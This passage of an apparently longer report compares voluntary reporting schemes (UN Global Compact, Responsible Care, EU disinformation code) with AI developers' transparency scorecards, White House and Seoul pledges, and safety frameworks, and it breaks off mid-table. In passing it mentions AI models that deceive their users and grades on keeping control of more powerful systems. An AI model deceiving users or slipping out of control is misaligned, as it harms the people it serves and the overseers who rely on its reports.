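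### What silence costs a company

Researchers can use an event study to estimate how failing to report affects a publicly traded company's share price. They predict how the share would have moved given the market as a whole, and treat the gap between that prediction and the actual price as the effect of the event. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* applies this method to companies that failed to report and finds an average loss of 1.6% relative to the market over five trading days.

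This result seems to conflict with the laboratory game of Jin, Luca and Martin, in which players didn't distrust silence enough. One reason may be that the Compact announces when a company has broken its promise to report, so investors don't have to notice the silence themselves or wonder whether a report was due. Professional investors may also be more suspicious than laboratory subjects. The estimate covers only listed companies, while most of the companies the Compact expels are small and unlisted.

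Investors also react to news about companies' conduct. *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles* (2016) examines news reports from 2009 to 2015 that publicly traded companies had broken the Compact's principles. Share prices fell significantly on the day of the news, and the losses lasted when the violation involved pollution, bribery or complicity in abuses, which tend to bring legal and economic consequences. The news came from outside the companies' own reports, so this penalty depends on someone discovering the violation. A company that fears the penalty has a reason to publish a bland report, because it would be labelled for not reporting, and a candid report could itself reveal the violation.

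### What the reports contained

The Compact itself found many reports thin. Berliner and Prakash describe a survey of 40 large companies in its annual review for 2008. The companies covered some principles in much more detail than others and wrote more about their commitments and management systems than about performance.

The Compact later sorted reports into levels according to what companies said they contained. Of the 2,423 reports filed in the first half of 2014, 198 (about one in twelve) reached the top level, "Advanced", while 1,930 were "Active" and 295 were "Learner", the level for reports that fell short of the minimum. The number of Advanced reports had risen by 32% in a year, which is some evidence of better content, but the levels were based on self-assessment and did not measure whether the statements were true.

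Ribeiro, Castelo Branco and Chaves (2024), in *Evaluating the UN Global Compact Communication on Progress*, take a more favourable view of the new questionnaire. They compare it with other reporting standards and conclude that companies can use it to measure themselves against their peers, because it collects many answers in one place and in the same form, free for anyone to read. Ribeiro, the lead author, works for the Compact. Their conclusion about the format is reasonable, but comparing two companies' answers is useful only if both have answered truthfully.

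### Whether members behaved better

Critics say the UN Global Compact allows "bluewashing", in which a company uses its association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract from a poor record. Defenders say members change through contact with better companies. Berliner and Prakash tested these two views against each other. If learning and shared norms are enough, members should improve more than non-members even though nobody monitors them.

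Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which only 42 were members of the Compact. For each year they used ratings by KLD, a firm that assessed companies' social and environmental records for investors. KLD marked various "strengths" and "concerns" as present or absent. The environmental strengths included recycling and pollution-prevention programmes, whether or not they worked well. The concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and trouble with regulators. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as costly to remove. Earlier research on the environmental ratings supports this distinction. It found that concerns were correlated with pollution both before and after the rating, while strengths were not.

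Companies that joined the Compact already had more strengths and more concerns than others, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. The researchers instead compared how much each group changed. For example, if members' average number of concerns rises from 1.0 to 1.6 after they join, while that of non-members rises from 0.3 to 0.4 over the same years, the method subtracts the non-members' increase of 0.1 from the members' 0.6 and attributes the remaining 0.5 to membership. This removes the effect of fixed differences between companies and of trends that affect them all.

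By this method, members' strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations relative to non-members', and their concerns rose by 0.71. Members adopted more policies and programmes, but their records on the costly matters got worse. Berliner and Prakash conclude that companies used membership strategically, taking cheap, visible steps and benefiting from the UN's reputation without changing their main business.

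The study has several weaknesses. It covered only 42 members, so a few companies could heavily influence the result. Most ratings were zero (90% for strengths and 83% for concerns), so one or two extra marks can look like a big change when measured in standard deviations. Membership might also draw attention to a company, leading KLD to find more concerns even if the company behaved no worse than before. The researchers tried to separate clean records from unexamined ones with another statistical model, but it could not also remove fixed differences between companies.

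They also tried to isolate the part of membership unrelated to a company's own situation, using the number of other companies in its sector that had joined, on the theory that companies copy their peers. This method gave estimates several times larger, 5.08 standard deviations for strengths and 3.53 for concerns, which are hard to believe as literal effects. The method may also be flawed, because if campaigners target a whole industry, its companies may join the Compact for protection while KLD records more concerns about all of them. Their second measure, the number of members in the same sector abroad, could share this problem when an industry is global, so the agreement between the two measures offers limited reassurance.

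There is little evidence that membership in the Compact improved conduct, and moderate evidence that it made conduct worse. Some earlier studies were more favorable. One, of about 2,000 of the world's largest companies, found that members more often had human rights policies. Another, of the 20 largest car makers and utilities, found that members more often reported under a leading international standard. A third, of the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange, found no effect on how they examined their human rights risks. Berliner and Prakash object that these studies did not measure performance directly or account for differences between companies that join and those that don't. Adopting a policy or publishing a report is also the kind of easy step that their own study found members taking.

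The Compact's defenders answer that critics hold it to the standard of a regulator, which it never claimed to be. Ribeiro and colleagues add that if the Compact imposed strict entry requirements, outsiders might take membership for a UN endorsement. These arguments explain the Compact's design, but members of a learning forum should still perform better than comparable outsiders, and the American members had an active local network to learn from. *The United Nations global compact*, a critical study that analyses the Compact as a club, concludes that it had not yet shown improvement across the board but that its leaders could still change the rules so that members gain by keeping their promises.

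### Responsible Care before and after outside certification

The American chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Member companies had to follow codes of practice on matters such as safety and pollution, but for many years they did not need an outside auditor to confirm that they did.

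Researchers could judge the results without relying on the programme's own reports. Since 1987 US law has required factories to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories estimate their own figures, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. Using these data, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members were reducing their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Both pairs of researchers blamed the lack of monitoring and sanctions. Members did face peer pressure, since they met regularly and all had an interest in restoring the industry's reputation.

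In 2005 the programme introduced third-party monitoring. Berliner and Prakash cite a later study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that participants then began to pollute less than non-participants. Their study is the closest this literature comes to a before-and-after test of outside checks, because the industry and the programme's aims stayed much the same. But it wasn't a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat. Companies that disliked the new requirement could leave, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect who stayed.

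Certification has not worked everywhere. Berliner and Prakash also review studies of ISO 14001, the audited environmental standard. Certified plants in the United States complied better with clean-air law, and those in Mexico reported better compliance, but British plants showed no improvement. ISO 14001 auditors mainly check whether a company has a working management system, and a company with a well-run system can still have high emissions.

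Companies have also improved without auditors. Those that joined the 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, cut their toxic emissions more than companies that stayed out. The programme set targets for 17 chemicals that companies already had to report to the public Toxics Release Inventory, so anyone could look up whether a participant's emissions had fallen. This compulsory reporting may have partly substituted for an audit.

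### Online platforms

Internet companies resemble AI developers more than chemical plants do, because there are few of them and outsiders see little of what happens inside. Google began publishing counts of government demands for user data in 2010. Other companies followed, several of them after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance raised suspicions that they were secretly cooperating with it.

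These reports are flawed because companies count demands in different ways and US law allows them to give the number of national-security demands only in broad ranges. But for years the large companies published them regularly, largely by choice. One likely reason is that the figures mostly reflect on governments. A company that reports a sharp rise in police demands admits no wrongdoing and may win some trust from its users, whereas a report on whether its own product is dangerous could reflect badly on the company.

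Nothing obliged the companies to continue, either, so whether they kept reporting could depend on the owner's attitude. Twitter had published transparency reports for a decade when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The company issued a brief update in April 2023 but did not publish another full report until September 2024.

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation asked platforms to report on their own conduct to the European Commission. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first version in 2018 and promised, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. European media regulators assessed the results in 2020 and complained that the platforms had not supplied the data needed to verify the claims in their reports. The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and policy, concluded in 2021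 that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable.

The Commission responded with a stronger code in 2022. It contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and signatories had to use a common reporting template with figures for individual countries. The first reports appeared in February 2023. The Commission said that Twitter's report was short of data and gave no information on its commitments to fact-checkers. The gap was obvious because the other signatories had filled in the same template. Even with the template, Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park found in *But did they really?* (2024) that the large platforms' reports often lacked the information the code asked for.

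Twitter left the code in May 2023. Because the code was voluntary, the scheme had no further penalty to apply, and the Commission could only remind Twitter of its duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators agreed to bring the code under that law from 1 July 2025. Signing remains voluntary. For the largest platforms that sign, compliance counts as evidence that they are meeting their legal duty to reduce risks, and their mandatory yearly audits cover the code's commitments.

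The prospect of legal force also made companies more careful about what they promised. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the code changed status. Because companies can't fail an audit on commitments they leave out, the audited code may produce more accurate reports but give the public fewer promises to rely on.

### When scrutiny reduces selective disclosure

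Twitter's report was obviously thin, but a company can also fill in most of a template and leave out the parts that matter. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) studied this in 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. This is the research on selective disclosure that *Work in Progress* summarised.

Researchers measured how selectively companies reported by comparing the share of environmental indicators a company disclosed with the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators covered. Suppose 20 indicators apply to a company and it reports 10. If those 10 account for only 10% of the damage its business is likely to cause, the gap between 50% and 10% measures how selective it has been. A company that reported only its two worst impacts would look more secretive on a simple count, but it would tell readers far more about the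 damage it causes.

The researchers found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to global norms of disclosure. Everyone knows that a coal-fired power company emits carbon dioxide, so it would be ridiculed for a report that focused on its office recycling. A company with less obvious impacts can leave them out with less risk.

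Scrutiny therefore seems to work best when critics already know what a report should contain. Complaints of bluewashing dogged the Compact from the start without reforming its members, but most of those complaints attacked the scheme in general. Critics of a single company need a specific omission to point to. The study does not establish whether the disclosed figures were true, and its indicators could be weighted only because economists had ways to estimate the damage from each kind of pollution.

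### What carries over to AI developers

The Compact's calendar is its easiest feature to copy. A fixed deadline, a public list of participants that missed it and a known date for expulsion made failure to report visible and, for listed companies, apparently costly. The Seoul commitments set no comparable penalty for a signatory that publishes nothing. A common template also helps, because readers can see what a participant left blank. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework for AI developers uses a shared set of questions in the same way.

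Neither feature did much to improve accuracy or conduct. Members of Responsible Care improved after outside monitoring began, and companies in the 33/50 programme improved where a separate public record, the Toxics Release Inventory, tracked the outcome. Nobody collects equivalent figures on how often AI models help with weapons research or deceive their users, so an AI pledge could fail as badly as Responsible Care did in its first years without anyone being able to show it.

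The Compact could easily replace the participants it expelled, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If one of them left a pledge, the pledge would no longer cover a large part of the technology, and the remaining signatories would be competing with a company free of their obligations. Whoever ran the scheme would hesitate to expel such a company, and the company would know that. Twitter's departure from the disinformation code shows the difficulty, though the EU had a law it could use instead.

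On the other hand, with only a handful of companies, officials and specialists can read every report closely, which nobody could do for 25,000. Unlike a small firm, a company that spends billions on training models can afford to write a report. If it publishes nothing, the reason is more likely to be secrecy, haste or fear of criticism than lack of staff.

AI developers' voluntary reporting will be harder to test statistically. Berliner and Prakash could compare the few members they studied with thousands of other companies. Nearly all the leading AI developers have signed some pledge, and the few that haven't differ from the rest in many other ways. Evidence about AI developers has to come from examining what each one promised, what it published and what outsiders found.

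## Scorecards of AI developers' disclosure since 2023

Two outside groups publish records on AI developers that are much more detailed than the UN Global Compact's list of missing reports. Academics at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to limit the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on their safety practices and openness.

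The average score in the academic index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as a general decline. But the criteria, the companies and the way the researchers gathered evidence also changed between the two editions, so the averages are not directly comparable.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

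A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that companies adapt to many uses. The researchers assess each company on one flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. Each indicator is worth one point, so a developer earns as much for disclosing who supplied the computing power as for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results with it.

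For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for information that ten companies had made public. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, instead asked companies to write a report that answered every indicator, and 14 of the 19 they approached agreed. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six others themselves: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent helped them search. For each company, it found information on an average of 13 indicators that the team had missed, and it missed information on an average of eight that the team had found.

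Two researchers then score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company receives its draft scores and can object, clarify its answers or disclose more. This stage raised the 2025 scores by an average of 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it did not respond to its draft scores.

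### What companies disclose least

The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Scores ranged from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta in 2023, and from 33 to 85 in 2024. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. On 29 July 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

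Companies disclose the least about their training data. They earned only 15% of the available points for describing its size and make-up, and eight of the 13 earned none. They scored little better on how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effect on the economy (29%). Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, stated what their models had cost to build.

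Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help a company sell its product, whereas plaintiffs could use risk results in a lawsuit against it.

Outsiders would also struggle to repeat most of the tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Anthropic's correction about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles concerned this kind of overlap.

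### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Changes in which companies the index covers account for about 11 of the 17 points that the average score lost. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 63 points, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

The other 6 points come from the nine companies scored in both years, whose average fell from 55.3 to 49.2.

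| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | company |
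| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | researchers |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

(In places the 2025 paper gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta, 43 and 28, but only 46 and 31 fit its published average.)

Seven of the nine companies lost points, and the median change was also a loss of 6, but the average depends heavily on a few large changes. Without Mistral and Meta, the remaining seven companies gained 1.6 points on average. Without IBM and Writer instead, the remaining seven lost 14.6 on average.

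Part of the fall may also come from who wrote the reports. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in openness. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others, on six indicators that depend on things that are public by nature, such as whether anyone can download the model. But a company writing its own report can also add facts that researchers could not have found by searching.

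Anthropic's and Mistral's scores may have fallen partly because the companies wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's scores are especially hard to compare because the company chose to be assessed on a model that anyone could download in the first year, but the model assessed in the second was closed. The other seven companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their average score fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

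The criteria changed as well. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 36 are revised, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Some criteria became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to earn. The researchers now asked only for the five largest sources of each kind of data, and gave credit to a company that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier that held it. The scores do not show the net effect, but the researchers wanted to make the standard more demanding, so the changes probably lowered scores overall.

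When comparing the same companies and the same method of reporting, there is little evidence that average disclosure fell in 2025, but better evidence of a split between kinds of company. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost 11.2 points on average, while IBM and Writer gained 23.5. Tougher indicators can't easily explain the split because they applied to every company, though the new set may have suited some businesses better.

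Scores since 2023 also do not show a steady decline. The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon scored far higher in 2025 than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI, which ranked first and second among the six in 2023, ranked last and second-to-last in 2025.

### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Some declines in disclosure do not depend on the scoring. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its flagship model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new flagship and referred instead to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (words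 or pieces of words) a year earlier.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 described how human reviewers and automated filters detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned offenders. The card for o3, the model assessed in 2025, gave much less detail about how OpenAI enforces its rules for users.

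Meta said it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 also listed the kinds of harmful request the model should refuse. Meta published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

A company can also make a vaguer disclosure without losing a point. AI21 Labs reported using 768 Nvidia and 2,048 Google chips in 2024, but in 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", with roughly 60% from Nvidia.

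These cases are good evidence that particular companies now publish less about their newest models. They are weaker evidence of a general trend, because Wan and colleagues chose them as examples of regression and did not count how many disclosures improved. Most of the cases also concern the resources that went into a model. Electricity use matters for the climate, but it reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's shorter account of how it handles misuse is more directly relevant to safety.

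### Whether being scored prompts disclosure

Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said at its launch in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to become more transparent. The 2024 edition offers some support for this hope, since companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each after the researchers asked them for reports. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44.

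Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the assessed model, and Writer disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. Many of the slighter disclosures concerned data labour, where several companies simply clarified that they had not used outside workers to prepare training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and its score rose by one point.

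It is less clear whether the public ranking or the request caused this. Bommasani and colleagues compare their index with two audits of face recognition software. The first found that three companies' products made far more errors for some demographic groups than for others. The second, a year later, found that those companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies tested for the first time had gaps about as large as the original ones. This suggests that public exposure led the first three to improve.

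The transparency index shows no such contrast. In 2024 the six developers new to the index averaged 57.5 points, and the eight already ranked averaged 58.3, so an earlier ranking seems to have made little difference. Sending each company precise questions and promising to publish the answers may have been enough to prompt disclosure. The newcomers could also have seen the first ranking and prepared for the second. All 14 developers had volunteered, so they were probably more willing to disclose than the companies that refused.

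The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and all seven that agreed in 2025 had taken part the year before. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and several others declined. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

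Companies that refused to take part faced different consequences. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined in 2025 and received no score. xAI came joint last after the researchers scored it without its help. If a company can escape a bad score by staying away, it has little reason to take part, and researchers lose a way to track companies that become more secretive.

Customers may put steadier pressure on companies than academics do. Some companies told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. In 2025 the four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests.

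The top scorers may also have less to hide. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million. By contrast, the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power revealed the least about how much they used. This fits the version of the ten-firm example in which disclosure harms the strongest firms most.

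### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI. In 2025 these five companies scored between 31 and 46, well below the three leaders and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no incentive to earn a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

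This is plausible, but the companies could have ended up in the middle without thinking about their rank. All five are large companies that guard details of their data and computing power and can afford staff to write policies. On average, they score considerably worse than non-members on disclosing what went into their models, and slightly better on disclosing what happens after release, where many points go to published rules for users and similar documents. A company that publishes what is easy to produce and withholds what is commercially sensitive would get a middling score.

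The companies' explanations support this second account. On 27 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Google said that precise figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to rivals and help attackers. OpenAI also let its score fall by 14 points from an already modest 49, which would be odd if it were managing its rank. But the two accounts could both be true, and the index isn't enough to tell them apart. It would help to see whether a member that received an unusually low score then disclosed more on sensitive subjects or only on easy ones.

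### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition since November 2024. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The organisers collected public material up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies on subjects they seldom describe in public, such as whistleblower protection and external testing. Seven specialists, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each domain. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and the final grades are averages.

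Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led every domain, including information sharing, except risk assessment. OpenAI led risk assessment because it had run a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Google DeepMind was third overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Grades across the industry were lowest for existential safety, which concerns how companies plan to keep control of far more powerful systems. No company scored higher than C− in that domain.

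Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. However, ranks cannot show whether the industry became more open, because one company can rise only if another falls.

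The reviewers' findings on safety frameworks are better evidence of the direction of change. As legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks. But all of them except xAI had also weakened or dropped promises to pause development. None of the three Chinese companies in the index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had published a framework.

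The two scorecards differ most on OpenAI, which came second of nine in the AI Safety Index but seventh of 13 in the 2025 transparency index. Their dates differ by about a year, and they also cover different subjects. Only ten of the 100 transparency indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. OpenAI earned seven of those ten points, level with Anthropic and behind only IBM. Writer earned four, although its total score was about twice OpenAI's. The overall transparency ranking can therefore be misleading for readers who care mainly about dangerous capabilities.

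Meta did badly on either reading of the 2025 index, with one point out of ten. xAI earned none.

### What a high score leaves open

Both scorecards depend largely on what companies say about themselves. IBM and Writer each earned a point for stating what their models cost, but nobody audited the figures. The transparency researchers accept only official company sources and exclude press reports because these may be biased or unconfirmed by the company. This makes the scoring consistent but excludes much of the evidence that could contradict a company's account. A developer that gave a detailed but false description of its safety tests could earn the same point as one that told the truth.

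The researchers also give companies an example of a good answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples. This is a sensible way to get comparable information, and IBM did disclose things that no other company would. But a high score partly reflects a company's skill at filling in the form. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that companies can game an index, and that in 2024 a company could choose its most transparent model for assessment.

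The index has drawn criticism since its first edition. Within weeks of that edition, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert published his objections in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). The index's researchers later had him review the indicators for the 2025 edition.

Neither group of scorers is fully detached from what it grades. The Stanford centre that houses the transparency index has partnerships with Google and IBM. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues its index covers.

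The transparency scores are easier to check than the AI Safety Index grades because the researchers publish each company's answers, so anyone who doubts IBM's 95 can recount the points. Grades in the AI Safety Index reflect seven reviewers' judgment of many kinds of conduct, including disclosure, military contracts and lobbying. The reviewers can therefore penalise a company whose actions contradict its reports, which they couldn't do using only yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or gave very different grades that averaged to one.

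## Pledges and safety frameworks compared with later conduct

Neither scorecard directly measures whether companies keep specific promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do this for the commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. They scored all 16 signatories: seven that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the companies' promises.

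### The White House commitments

The eight commitments cover subjects from safety testing to watermarks. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. For example, one sentence about empowering safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children became four indicators. The researchers then searched for what each company had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, a lower rate than in the 2025 transparency index. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises such as "advancing privacy", which people can reasonably interpret differently.

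The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Scores were lowest on the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average here was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect threats from its own staff. (In one place the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores of the individual companies.)

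A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to show that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but not say how, because the details could help a thief. It may also lack the authority to reveal what it has told a government or another company.

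A point also does not prove that a company kept its promise. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the signatories made no models that produce either, so they could earn the points without doing anything. Wang and colleagues also credited steps that supported a commitment without deducting anything for steps that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are therefore best read as measuring how well companies document their follow-through.

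Even so, some of the missing disclosures are hard to excuse. Eight companies scored zero on the promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws through bounties and similar schemes. A bounty is of little use if outsiders don't know about it, so secrecy can't explain a missing one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments name, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government. By contrast, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities.

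The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. These scores don't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because the study includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before the pledge. It therefore doesn't allow the comparison that Berliner and Prakash made for the UN Global Compact. Companies that already tested their models carefully may have found the commitments easy to sign.

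Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a precise goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also recommend that commitments fit the company's business, because a promise to guard model weights means little from a firm that hardly develops models. Finally, they recommend letting the public check the results, for instance by requiring each signatory to report after six months on what it did to meet each commitment. Like the Compact's yearly deadline, this requirement would expose companies that published nothing, but it would not ensure that the reports were accurate.

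### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments, signed in May 2024, are easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

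The Future of Life Institute recorded the position of nine companies in June 2026:

| Company | Signed | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes, since September 2023 |
| OpenAI | yes | yes, since December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes, since May 2024 |
| Meta | yes | yes, since February 2025 |
| xAI | yes | draft in February 2025, fuller version in August 2025 |
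| Mistral | yes | no |
| Z.ai | yes | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no |

Two of the seven signatories in this group had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

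The pledge had little to do with the first three frameworks, which the companies announced before the summit. The practice later spread to other companies. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that their effectiveness was still uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether the companies apply their frameworks. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress, but Anthropic's status comes from the company's own answer to a survey.

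### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Developers answer the same questionnaire, which covers seven areas, including how they assess risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

Of the same nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The remaining three are Chinese and so fall outside the G7. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's index still cited a 2025 submission for each company that reported, so it offers no evidence that any of them had reported again. A single questionnaire response can't show a decline because it covers a company's practices at only one date.

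The institute calls all three submissions "substantive", which is a judgment about effort. Its indicator is meant to record participation, not whether the answers are accurate. The three companies that answered already published long system cards and safety frameworks, while those that published less did not answer.

### When a company would pause

Safety frameworks contain more specific promises than the joint pledges do. The comparison below uses the versions that the Future of Life Institute examined for its July 2026 index.

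| Company and version | When it would hold back | How it defines thresholds | Who outside the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Delays its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safeguards | Mostly in words, with a doubling of the pace of AI progress as the test for automated research | A yearly review of procedures, and a full review of some risk reports |
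| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halts development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards | Almost entirely in words | Security auditors for High models, other evaluators when OpenAI thinks them warranted |
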